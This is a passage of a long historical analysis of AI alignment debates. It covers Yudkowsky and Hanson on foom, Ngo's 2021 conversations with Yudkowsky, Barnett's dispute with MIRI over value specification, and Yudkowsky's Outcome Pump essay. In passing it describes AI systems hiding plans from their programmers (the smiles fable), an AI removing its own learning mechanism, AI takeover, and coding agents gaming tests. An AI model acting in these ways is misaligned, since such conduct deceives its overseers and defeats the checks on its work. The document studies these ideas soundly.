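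Sotala is careful with much of the argument, but his closing section summarises Yudkowsky's view by quoting a paragraph of 7 December, which he attributes to Hanson. He then adds Yudkowsky's complaints about Hanson's economic models, but leaves out the two-year foom and the correction about values. Anyone who read only the summary would therefore get Yudkowsky's claim about speed in its most extreme form, partly in Hanson's words. An editor's note warns that many other quotations in the chapter are unmarked, which makes it even harder to tell who is speaking.

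Sotala handles his own additions better, since he puts them under the label "Analysis". In one, he borrows Amdahl's law from computer science. Suppose a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one capability, and the group makes that capability n times better. Its overall performance then improves in proportion to

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If f is one half, even an unlimited improvement only doubles the total. An AI that gets half of what it needs from outside suppliers can't race ahead just by improving itself, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AI being nearly self-sufficient. This is a useful rational reconstruction, and the label makes it clear that Yudkowsky didn't write it.

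In February 2013 Hanson summarised the debate again, this time describing the AI's takeover as happening "over a short time (e.g., a weekend)". The weekend was only an example, and Yudkowsky did think a very fast foom was possible. But readers could easily conclude that the argument fails if the growth takes a year, and Yudkowsky had already denied this in a reply to Hanson. In the same post Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's description of him as having one true analogy for AI. He said he had argued only that past jumps in economic growth provide a useful, if weak, starting estimate.

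### The conversation with Richard Ngo

By 2021, AI had made great progress without rewriting itself. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed this with Yudkowsky in a series of online chats that Soares moderated. Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The first post, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, describes the logs as a complete record with very light editing.

In the second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky start with Ngo's claim that Yudkowsky's early writing focused too much on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Ngo suspected the same fault in Yudkowsky's current argument about consequentialism, roughly the idea that a very capable AI will choose its actions by working out where they lead.

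Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, and even called it foreseeable, but he described a different one. He said he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" by concentrating on an interesting way for AI to become powerful and on his strongest argument against Hanson. He had missed that Hanson's case for slow progress could fail earlier for the boring reason that researchers could use 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and get results. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers. Its ideas about serving those users may have been fine, but it never got to use them.

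Ngo thought the distinction between a correct argument about the wrong subject and an incorrect argument was mostly semantic. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's forecast implicitly assumed that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. With that premise included, the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to say such premises out loud.

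If Yudkowsky trusted abstractions too much in 2008, he may have been doing so again in his newer argument about consequentialism. That argument is less doubtful if, as he believed, he had only overlooked a duller route to powerful AI. This gave him a reason to prefer his own diagnosis, though he did say that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in similar ways.

Yudkowsky had so far disputed Ngo's criticism more than the reading behind it, but about half an hour in he disputed the reading as well. He said that Ngo tended to treat as central whatever point the other person had got stuck on. He said he had "always" claimed that once AI was capable enough, self-improvement would take it much further, and had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality that way.

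The 2008 posts support part of this. On 9 December 2008 Yudkowsky gave three short arguments for a sudden takeoff and said that any one of them might be enough. In the one about hardware, he wrote that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much computing power. That argument doesn't involve an AI rewriting itself, and his confession to Ngo understates how close it came to what he said he had missed. He had also told Hanson that it would take years to push an AI up to the critical point.

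But "always" is too strong. Sotala lists three paths that Yudkowsky thought possible in 2008. In one, an AI less intelligent than its makers improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then goes far beyond it. In another, which Yudkowsky considered less likely, researchers push an AI up to average human ability without much help from the AI. His list of positions put the start of strong self-improvement "probably considerably before" an AI slightly smarter than a human. He could reply that an AI might be general, meaning able to handle many kinds of task, well before it is as clever as a person. That would make his 2021 statement consistent with the old posts, but he drew this distinction for Ngo, after researchers had shown that AI could improve quickly without rewriting itself.

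Later in the conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over whether a theory has to make new predictions before anyone should trust it. Ngo protested that he had never recommended feeling helpless without such predictions. Soares suggested that each man paraphrase the other to the other's satisfaction, an exercise close to an Ideological Turing Test. Yudkowsky said he would find it harder than usual because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type, and they moved on without trying.

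### Rohin Shah's summary

Rohin Shah summarised Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion for his Alignment Newsletter and sent them a draft in November 2021. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes the resulting emails. Shah had introduced the argument as Yudkowsky's "main argument" for pessimism. Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself, because he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions. Shah changed the wording to "His argument in this dialogue" in the published summary (Alignment Newsletter, 2022).

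Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's report that he found it "plausible", though unlikely, that fairly narrow AI systems could help to save the world by doing alignment research. He said the idea was not plausible at all. Shah pointed out that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Shah was right about the word, but Yudkowsky had used it only to rank one miracle above others, and Shah's sentence left out that he had called the idea a miracle. When Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the idea or Shah's account of Ngo's position, Yudkowsky said he meant the idea and wouldn't presume to say on Ngo's behalf whether the summary was good.

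Removing the phrase "main argument" made the summary more accurate but left readers unable to tell how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on the argument. Shah asked whether it was one of several fairly independent reasons for pessimism, so that refuting it would hardly matter, or the main reason in a form adapted to Ngo. He also asked what the main argument was, if there was one. The published emails don't answer either question.

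## Whether MIRI said human values would be hard to specify

Hanson and Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about arguments he was still making. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a frequent writer on LessWrong, told Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger what he thought they had claimed in their texts from 2013 to 2017. All three began their replies by denying something Barnett had not said.

### Barnett's argument

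OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded their requests loosely. Some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong to expect AIs to struggle with human values. MIRI's side answered that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about those values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this exchange left something out.

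He separated three achievements. An AI may understand human values, so that it knows what people would approve of. People may have a usable function, which takes any outcome and returns a rating close to the one an ordinary person would give. And an AI may care about that function, so that it acts to make the rating high. Understanding doesn't guarantee a usable function, because an AI that understands perfectly well might lie about an outcome or stay silent. But someone who had the function could in principle plug it into a general-purpose maximizer. Barnett called the task of getting the function value specification, or value identification. His argument runs roughly as follows:

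1. MIRI's authors wrote that it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes as humans would.
2. They treated this as a separate difficulty from making an AI care about the function.
3. GPT-4 can rate outcomes almost as well as an ordinary person, and does so openly when asked.
4. So the function is easier to get than they said, and they should now think alignment easier than they did.

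Barnett wrote that MIRI had never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, and he later repeated this in a note at the top of the post. He also said that GPT-4 did not show how to make an AI care.

His definition of the function is less careful. The main text requires a function "that can be optimized safely", but a footnote requires only that it match ordinary people's judgements fairly accurately. Suppose a function rates 999 outcomes in every 1,000 correctly and wildly overrates the other one. Someone who asks it about ten ordinary outcomes will see no mistakes 99% of the time. But a machine that searches a million outcomes for the highest rating will find about a thousand overrated ones, and will probably choose one of them. Much of the dispute over the old texts depends on which of these functions their authors meant.

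### The cauldron and the smiles

Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and Soares gave one at Google that drew on it. Both used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In the transcript of the Stanford talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broom this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty.

The broom floods the workshop for two reasons. U leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether anyone gets killed. U also gives the broom no reason to stop, since one more bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

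Barnett relied more on the later talk. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, called the flood "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's function left out other things he cared about. The broom does what it is told, so Barnett had good reason to think the story was about what goes into the function. Soares also showed a diagram with two arrows, and said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the part of the AI that chooses actions was properly connected to its result. Barnett took these to be two separate problems: getting the function, and making the AI care about it.

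Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one in the comments on Barnett's post. He said the broom example showed how hard it is to define a preference over whole states of the world such that maximizing it fills the cauldron and does no serious harm, not that the broom misunderstood the word "fill". He also noticed that Barnett had used a sentence about whether "the objectives we've specified are correct" as if it explained the diagram. That sentence came from the start of the talk, where it introduced a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

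That correction is fair, but it doesn't help MIRI much. Russell's first worry in the quotation is that the utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Bensinger's own account of the cauldron also supports most of Barnett's historical claim. If a preference that is safe to maximize is hard to define, then specifying the function is hard, regardless of whether the AI would adopt it.

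The abstract of the Stanford talk is even better evidence for Barnett. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily smart agent could get it to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. He assumed for the sake of argument that the agent would have whatever preferences its makers wrote down, but still doubted that they could write down the right ones.

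In the talk, Yudkowsky also told a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it makes people happy. When it gets smarter, it proposes injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then plans to make brains produce their own opiates, and hides the plan because it can tell the programmers would object. In the end it may fill galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces. Barnett took the fable to mean that value identification was one of the main reasons alignment is hard. Bensinger replied that the AI's problem is not a lack of understanding, since it converses in English and can model its programmers' psychology. That is true, but Barnett had not said that the AI lacked understanding.

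Bensinger's other, better point was that smiles stood for any goal that seems nice and works while an AI pursues it weakly, including goals far more complex than smiles. The talk supports this reading. Yudkowsky said that optimizing hard enough tends to lead to some weird edge of the possible solutions, a problem he called edge instantiation. He also warned that good behaviour in tests of a weaker AI doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a smarter one. So he did say the function would be hard to specify, but he meant a function that stays safe when something smarter than the people who wrote it maximizes it. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary moral questions are only weak evidence about how hard it is to specify such a function.

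### Learning values from examples

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discussed how to get such a function without writing it out. He argued that specifying by hand what a machine should value is "difficult if not impossible". He then said the same of writing a rule to recognise cats in a video, though a program can learn to recognise them from labelled examples. Barnett concluded in 2023, as Soares already had, that the complexity of human values mainly shows that AIs will have to learn them.

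Soares also expected value learning to be difficult. A system trained on examples of happy people and suffering people might come to value puppets that act happy, because nobody had labeled puppets as worthless. A system that identifies diamonds by their carbon atoms might lose track of them after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. A system might also remove its own learning mechanism if it predicted that further learning would make it care less about what it currently values.

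Barnett quoted a later version of the paper, in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger quoted the next sentences, where Soares says the method must keep working as the AI's picture of the human changes from a simple reward function to a fuzzy object built of cells and atoms. Bensinger took the task to be finding the part of the AI that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. The context favours his reading, and GPT-4's answers in English don't accomplish that task.

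Soares defended himself by quoting the statement in the paper's abstract that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He took this as a sign that he was not rewriting his old view with hindsight. But the sentence comes from the later version's abstract. The original abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), suits Barnett's position better, because it warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

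The change to the abstract does not show that Soares changed his view. He had already written in the introduction to the 2015 version that a system smart enough to work out what its makers intended would not necessarily do it, and both versions long predate GPT-4. The same introduction supports Barnett, because Soares presented two requirements for a safe system there, that it learn detailed information about what people value and that it "be motivated by this knowledge".

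MIRI's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has the same two parts. It includes a section titled "Value Specification". Barnett quoted a passage in which they call it implausible, if not impossible, to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form. Bensinger pointed to the paragraph before it, where they say it isn't enough for a system to figure out the intended goals, because its makers must also build it to pursue them.

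Bensinger explained that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly chose the name "value specification" for the part of alignment that would remain once someone could reliably make an AI maximize diamonds. MIRI thought this part was "smallish but nontrivial", and Bensinger suspected that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing. His explanation partly confirms Barnett's reading, because an AI that reliably maximizes diamonds has already adopted the goal its makers chose, and the remaining work is mostly to give it a better goal.

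"Smallish" is hard to reconcile with another MIRI document. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda whose co-authors included Yudkowsky, named "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment. The other was designing systems that avoid harm even when their objective function is somewhat wrong. Taylor was choosing problems that machine learning researchers could work on, so the list is not a ranking of everything MIRI worried about. Still, a reader in 2016 would not have guessed from it that specification was a small problem.

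### The Arbital pages

Barnett took his definition from Arbital's entry on value identification, which describes the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". Bensinger reasonably objected that the entry was only three sentences long and that he couldn't tell from it whether the outcomes had to be pinpointed in the agent's beliefs or in its goals.

Barnett had better evidence in another Arbital page, on the problem of fully updated deference. Bensinger's readers, including Barnett, would naturally assume Yudkowsky wrote it. The page's author wrote that ideally we'd want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns our true notion of value "in all its glory". He thought such a function would probably solve "the whole problem", but wrote that as of 2017 every formal proposal of the sort he wanted had quickly failed. Barnett quoted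 this after Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. The page contradicts Bensinger about the function's importance.

It is less clear that GPT-4 comes close to being this function. GPT-4 rates outcomes described in words, and those words already identify the people and the cauldron. The function on the Arbital page would have to identify them in the physics, which is the difficulty Soares illustrated with diamonds and atoms.

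Barnett offered two ways to read the page. Either Yudkowsky was demanding a function far better than human judgement, which is more than survival requires, or he thought in 2017 that even a function about as good as human judgement was out of reach. To support the second reading, Barnett cited Arbital pages on AIs that carry out limited tasks. Yudkowsky wanted people to build these AIs before anything more ambitious, but even for them, the pages listed learning from training data which outcomes are valuable as a hard problem.

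Another possibility is that a function describes a modest goal but still has to withstand a very powerful search for ways to satisfy it. Bensinger gave an example of such a goal in the comments, saying he would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology for scanning and emulating human brains and then shut itself down. He saw no need for the AI to solve any new problems in moral philosophy.

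### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

The title of Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" became the slogan of MIRI's side. By 2023 people used it to mean that an AI might understand what we want and not care about it. Barnett reread the essay and found a somewhat different argument. Bensinger's AI cares fully about the utility function its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. The programmers can't solve this by telling the AI to become friendly once it is smart enough to know what friendliness is, because they would have to code that instruction too, before they fully understood it themselves.

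Bensinger agreed with this reading. He thought he would have endorsed the slogan's usual meaning in 2013, but he recalled that the essay did not make that point explicitly. He also doubted its assumption that programmers could give an AI a hand-written utility function. Barnett had read the essay more accurately than people who quoted only its title. But Bensinger had written it soon after learning about the subject, before he worked at MIRI. Some of MIRI's staff liked it, so it is weak evidence of what they thought.

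The essay does help explain why specification once looked so important. If programmers must settle the utility function before the AI is clever enough to understand them, its understanding comes too late to help. Barnett suggested in a footnote that MIRI's authors had expected AIs to understand language only just before they became dangerous. Bensinger had already said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AIs to get so good at language so early. This may be the best historical point in Barnett's post, since it identifies an expectation that proved wrong and that at least one of MIRI's authors admits having held.

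Barnett also supported the point with a much weaker quotation. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The commenter was arguing that AI would take less than a few decades to get from understanding a sentence to controlling Earth's destiny. Barnett later said this gave "some support" to the claim that Yudkowsky had seen AIs' late understanding of human concepts as a major part of the alignment problem. Bensinger was right to object, because a forecast about timing doesn't show what Yudkowsky thought would make alignment easier.

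### Replies to a claim Barnett had disclaimed

Yudkowsky opened his reply by saying that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He added that anyone whose close reading suggested otherwise had reached a contradiction and should start over. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected that reading, and guessed that Yudkowsky was responding to a "stock character" made up of earlier critics.

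In the rest of his reply, which was more relevant, Yudkowsky said that nobody has a straightforward way of getting anything into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder and more dangerous. He said better predictions of human approval help only as smoother ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. This is a reason to think GPT-4 doesn't make alignment much easier, but it doesn't settle whether MIRI's authors had said a usable function would be hard to get. Yudkowsky did acknowledge that they had worded their explanations before GPT-4 existed, and so had not guarded against this misunderstanding.

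Soares made the same mistake at first, but when Barnett corrected him, he apologised and tried several paraphrases. In the one Barnett chose as the closest, the argument was that Soares had expected getting an AI to answer everyday moral questions to take a lot of work, and that since it took little, human values must be easier to extract from data than he had thought. Finding words that Barnett would accept as his own was close to passing an Ideological Turing Test, and it let Soares answer the actual argument. He replied that the hard part of specification was to single out things that remain worth having under very strong optimization, which answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not achieve.

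Soares also remembered Yudkowsky describing an AI that shows humans something that looks good but isn't, to test whether its real objective is what they value or only what they approve of. Soares had not looked for the text, so his memory is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's 2016 remarks on edge instantiation, which make a similar point.

Barnett complained in an addendum that readers had upvoted the three replies even though all of them misread him. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, thought Barnett's real claim was close to the one he disclaimed and false for the same reason. Langosco argued that MIRI had never said it would be hard to build an AI that understands human values as well as GPT-4 does and answers as honestly. Barnett replied that MIRI didn't need to have said exactly that, because it had said value specification would be hard.

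Both men have a point. MIRI could hardly have discussed a system like GPT-4 in 2015, so it's unreasonable to expect a statement about one. But to apply MIRI's statements to GPT-4, Barnett has to add the premise that a model that answers questions about outcomes counts as the function MIRI wanted. He gives reasons for this premise, but it isn't in the old texts.

### Whether MIRI should have changed its mind

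One commenter summarized the disagreement as two short speeches. In the first, Yudkowsky says that an AI won't come to care about human values by chance, because they are complex and so a small target. In the second, Barnett replies that a short piece of code can now call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Bensinger answered that an equally short piece of code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Since people can already make human-level moral judgements, he asked what was gained by having a machine make them.

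Another commenter replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know less about its situation, while a language model built into the AI would have neither handicap. Barnett suggested that a language model could serve as a reward model, which scores another AI's behaviour during training. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of producing a safe AI of roughly human ability, if someone also solved inner alignment.

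Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said that the inner alignment Barnett was assuming sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". He argued that even an AI that had learned to seek high scores from the reward model might read a paper containing text to which the reward model wrongly gave a high score, and would then produce that text, however harmful it was. By this point they were discussing how useful GPT-4 could be, which is a question for rational reconstruction, and answering it would not help establish what Soares meant in 2015.

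Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted that GPT-4's common sense had to count as some evidence, given how people would have reacted if it had none. How much it should count depends on what someone expected beforehand. Suppose a researcher gives alignment a 30% chance of going well, and would lower that to 10% if language models turned out to be bad at moral questions. If p is the probability she gave to their being good at them, and x is her estimate after finding out that they are, then

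0.3 = p·x + (1 − p)·0.1.

If p was 50%, x is 50%, but if p was 95%, x is only about 31%. Good answers shouldn't reassure her if bad answers would not have worried her at all.

Bensinger admitted he was surprised by how early AIs got good at language, so he can't have been 95% sure of it. But all three men said that this ability had little to do with their reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky called the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, and the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because its inner workings are so opaque. Barnett's quotations show that MIRI's authors thought the function would be hard to get, but not how much of their pessimism rested on that belief, so the quotations can't establish that they should have changed their minds much.

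Barnett seems to have noticed part of this problem, since he wrote in a footnote that MIRI should probably change its mind even if he had misread Soares. That may be true, but showing it would require an argument about what Soares believed in 2023, and quotations from 2016 aren't enough for that.

### Three people as one speaker

Barnett acknowledged that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each had nuanced views, but he thought they broadly agreed on this topic. He then wrote a single speech for "MIRI people", which he called a caricature and offered to correct. In it they say that learning to point an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the problem, and choosing the right direction is the other 1%. Soares had written that "the lion's share" was pointing an AI at anything at all, and in the comments he put choosing something worth optimizing for at under 20%. That second part could therefore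 be much larger, and deserve more attention, than the caricature suggests.

They also differed about how good the function would have to be. Soares said his answer was close to the view that human-level moral judgement is not good enough. Bensinger told another commenter that he did not think this was the main point of disagreement.

The three men did encourage Barnett to treat them as a group. Yudkowsky wrote that "MIRI is always in every instance" talking about preferences when it discusses this subject, and Bensinger often wrote "we". Barnett could fairly hold them to such statements. But a general claim about MIRI needs more support than one member's essay, especially if he wrote it before he joined.

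### Assessments a year later

A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but said he had worded it carelessly. He now said that many people who theorised about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong, had expected a general AI to pursue the exact goal it was given, however badly that goal captured what its designers wanted. Language models usually do what their users mean, so he thought this worry did not apply to them.

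The restatement is clearer, but it is harder to check because it no longer names anyone. It is also further from what Soares wrote. One of Barnett's examples is an AI that misinterprets an English instruction by taking it too literally. Soares had written in 2015 that the agent was not deliberately misinterpreting its goals, and that the problem was what the goals left out.

Language models in 2026 still usually do what their users mean, but coding agents sometimes game the tests meant to check their work. This gaming weakens Barnett's evidence somewhat, because a model can understand what its user wants and still do something else, but it is not evidence about what MIRI wrote before 2018.

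In a LessWrong review of the post, Seth Herd also called it "extremely important but not well executed" and thought Barnett's confrontational tone had probably kept the discussion from making progress. Another reviewer blamed the replies, which he found defensive and aimed at claims Barnett had not made. Yudkowsky had since added a note to his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" denying that it was a parable about AI, and the same reviewer found this implausible.

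This reviewer is right about how the replies began, though Soares and Bensinger went on to answer Barnett's actual claim. The reviewer also wrote that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form. That would support Barnett if it were true of MIRI, but the reviewer was speaking for a whole community and quoted nobody.

Herd preferred a pair of dialogues that may have grown out of the dispute. In one of them, "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes", the speakers are an invented pessimist, Doomimir, and an invented optimist, Simplicia. Like Kripkenstein, these characters can defend a position without anyone having to prove that a real person held it. Readers who want to know what Yudkowsky or Soares believed in 2016 still have to consult the talks and papers.

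## What an author's later note can settle about an old essay

Some critics who thought GPT-4 had proved MIRI wrong cited a short essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, long before the talks and papers Barnett relied on. The essay is about a magical device and a burning building. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to correct what he saw as a misreading. That October, he and Barnett argued in the comments about the essay's purpose.

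### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that contains a tiny time machine. It keeps resetting time until the outcome its user has chosen occurs. The user can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own chance of a reset. If an outcome would normally have probability P, and the Pump resets time with probability r when that outcome occurs, the chance that it ends up happening is proportional to

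P × (1 − r).

If a fair coin flip has a 99% chance of leading to a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the weights without a reset are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

Suppose a man in a wheelchair has a Pump in his pocket, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English, so he holds up a photograph for its scanners to find her and sets it to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump has a button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids futures in which anyone presses that button, so a burning beam kills the man before he can reach it.

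The man could have forbidden explosions, but then his mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky thinks the man wanted his mother to go on living but asked for distance instead. The man also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, whether the family dog dies, and about many other things he wouldn't think of while making the wish. A description of all his judgements would be finite but long. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie with that morality wouldn't need to hear the wish.

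### The note of May 2024

In the note, Yudkowsky wrote that people were presenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected it to be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He denied having expected this, as he had to Barnett, and added that the essay doesn't argue for it. The essay's example isn't literally about an AI, and he said he would have used one that was if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. This complexity matters to a larger argument about AI because it affects how much a superintelligence would have to want, as opposed to know.

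Yudkowsky's later note carries different weight on three easily confused questions: what the sentences in the 2007 essay mean, what he intended by publishing them, and what people later used them for. Anyone can check the sentences, so his word on their meaning counts no more than another careful reader's. He is the best single witness to his intentions, but he wrote the note more than sixteen years later, in the middle of a dispute about whether he had been wrong. He has no special authority on how other people used the essay.

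The reading Yudkowsky rejects has little support in the text. The Pump has no beliefs, so it can't misunderstand anyone. The man gives it a bad measure, and it produces what that measure specifies. Near the start of the essay, Yudkowsky allows for a genie that people could safely ask to do whatever they should wish for. Such a genie could hardly be safe without knowing what people value. The reading also fails Skinner's rule, since Yudkowsky could hardly have been brought to accept it. He said in another 2024 comment that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict how people would want the rescue to go, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

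Yudkowsky wrote that comment to a reader who thought the essay had aged badly because language models carry out requests much as people intend them. His reply was mostly about prediction. The reader answered that he had been talking about what the models do as well as what they understand, and Barnett agreed with him. Replies to Barnett's 2023 post had missed the point in the same way. Another commenter, Gwern, gave a better answer, with an example of a system that understood what a user wanted and did something else. He had asked ChatGPT every week for a poem that didn't rhyme. The poems nearly always rhymed, though ChatGPT could correctly identify the rhyming words when he complained.

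In the note, Yudkowsky denied only that the example is literally about an AI. The LessWrong reviewer who found the note implausible had taken it as a denial that the essay is a parable about AI, but was right that Yudkowsky had AI in mind. In "Lost Purposes", published on 25 November 2007, he linked to the essay and complained about people who make wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". In an early comment under the essay, he warned a reader that a strong enough Pump could wish for stronger Pumps, which could wish for stronger ones still. He told Hanson something similar about self-improving AI a year later.

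When a commenter put some of this evidence to him, Yudkowsky agreed that the essay "certainly bears upon AI". He said he had chosen an unintelligent mechanism to discuss the task itself, apart from any machine that might perform it. This explanation fits the story well, and it means that critics gain little by showing that the essay is a parable about AI. The same commenter observed that when Jesus compares the kingdom of heaven to a pearl, he doesn't mean that heaven can be found inside oysters. Likewise, the Pump's lack of understanding needn't carry over to AI.

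### The charge of anachronism

Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him. He repeated his disclaimer from 2023 and tried again to explain what he meant. He took Yudkowsky's general argument, "here and elsewhere", to be that human values are complex, so it is hard to get an AI to care about them. He admitted that Yudkowsky doesn't say this in the essay. He objected that an AI would only need to care about the outcome-rating function from his 2023 post, and that a reference to that function is short, however complicated the function is.

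Yudkowsky answered that the essay is about how much has to get into the AI, and that having a perfect evaluator doesn't change that amount. He added that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If the function is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button works just as well.

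Barnett replied that he was making a narrow point about outer alignment, and that the difficulty of inner alignment didn't rebut it. He thought the essay clearly portrays an outer alignment problem, whether or not Yudkowsky intended one. He was responding to what Yudkowsky had written, "rather than what was in your head at the time", which he said he couldn't know.

Yudkowsky called the distinction between outer and inner alignment "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian". Somebody else had invented it years after the essay, and he didn't regard it as a clear division. He said the essay shows that nobody can express what they want by putting crisp physical conditions on the world, and that this is true. He asked Barnett to treat whether later ideas offer a way round the problem as a separate question. Barnett said he had used "outer alignment" only to describe the difficulty of defining precisely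 what you want, and had never suggested that Yudkowsky knew the term in 2007.

As a description, the label satisfies Skinner's rule fairly easily. What Barnett said he meant by it is close to Yudkowsky's own summary of the essay, and an author can accept a paraphrase in words he didn't have at the time. The label fits unusually well because the Pump has no goals of its own and so can't adopt the wrong one. Everything that goes wrong in the story comes from the measure the man gives it. Yudkowsky had himself used "inner alignment" in 2022 to explain a paperclip example from 2003, and he told Barnett that he sometimes used the terms where they seemed to fit unambiguously. If he may apply them to his old writing, a critic may do so too.

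But Barnett also used the label to draw a conclusion. When Yudkowsky said nobody has a way of pointing an AI at anything, Barnett set this aside as a matter of inner alignment. That is justified only if alignment splits into two problems that people can make progress on separately. Yudkowsky rejected this split for the kind of question Barnett was asking, which was what someone would gain from having a reliable evaluator. A historian can therefore write that the essay describes what people now call an outer alignment problem, but it would be anachronistic to write that Yudkowsky saw it in 2007 as a separate problem whose solution would, by his own standards, leave less to do.

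Barnett was also too quick to call Yudkowsky's intentions unknowable. The essay, its date, the posts around it and the early comments all provide evidence of them. Barnett needed that evidence himself, because he was criticising a larger argument that, by his own account, the essay doesn't state. The claim that the essay served that argument in 2007 is partly a claim about what Yudkowsky was doing when he wrote it.

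Yudkowsky's request to keep the narrow point separate from the larger argument was reasonable, but Barnett had mostly done this already. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett had never called the essay wrong taken by itself, and that his 2023 post used it in only two minor ways. Barnett distanced himself from the critics who misread it, and he quoted the passage about describing "all the judgments you would make" to show that Yudkowsky wanted a machine to have an ordinary person's values, not those of an idealised human. That is a fair reading of the passage, though Yudkowsky's safe genie does what people *should* wish for, which may go beyond what they would actually choose.

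### Whether the narrow point is true

Yudkowsky told Barnett flatly that the essay's point is true. Another reader had objected that the Pump, as described, would hardly ever blow up the building, because it only adjusts the odds of things that might happen anyway. On this view, only wishes for very unlikely things are dangerous. If firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and there was a 1 in 10 million chance of an explosion that threw her clear, the rescue would start out 100,000 times as likely. The explosion would become the more likely outcome only if the man's settings favoured it by more than that. In the essay's example of a machine that pays out money, a $100 payout gets only ten times the weight of a $10 one.

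Other readers answered that the probabilities physics assigns to events may look nothing like a person's expectations, and they never agreed on what the Pump would do. The objection does seem to refute the claim that no wish is safe, but it weakens the point about complexity less. A gentle push is safe because the world already contains firefighters, who share the man's values and will carry his mother out alive without being told to. If he pushes much harder for distance, he can't rely on them.

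The reader who thought the essay had aged badly suspected that Yudkowsky no longer held its strongest claim, the one about an entire human morality. As evidence, the reader quoted a later Arbital page, which he took to mean that a genie could carry out wishes as intended without sharing all of human morality. If Yudkowsky has dropped the claim, refuting it refutes the 2007 essay but not necessarily anything he believes now.

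### Two arguments from complexity

The essay by itself doesn't show that alignment is hard. One commenter in the October thread wrote out two arguments that would get from one to the other. Both start from the essay's lesson, that people who try to write down what they want will fail, and so what they want must be complex. Both also assume that an AI will get its values from some process that makes certain values more likely than others. After that they differ. One could be called the argument from chance:

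1. Nobody knows how to steer the process towards any specific values.
2. Left to itself, the process probably favours simple values over complex ones.
3. Human values are complex.
4. So an AI is unlikely to end up with human values.

The other could be called the argument from pointing:

1. The more complex a set of values is, the harder it is to point at.
2. The harder it is to point at, the more work it takes to give an AI those values.
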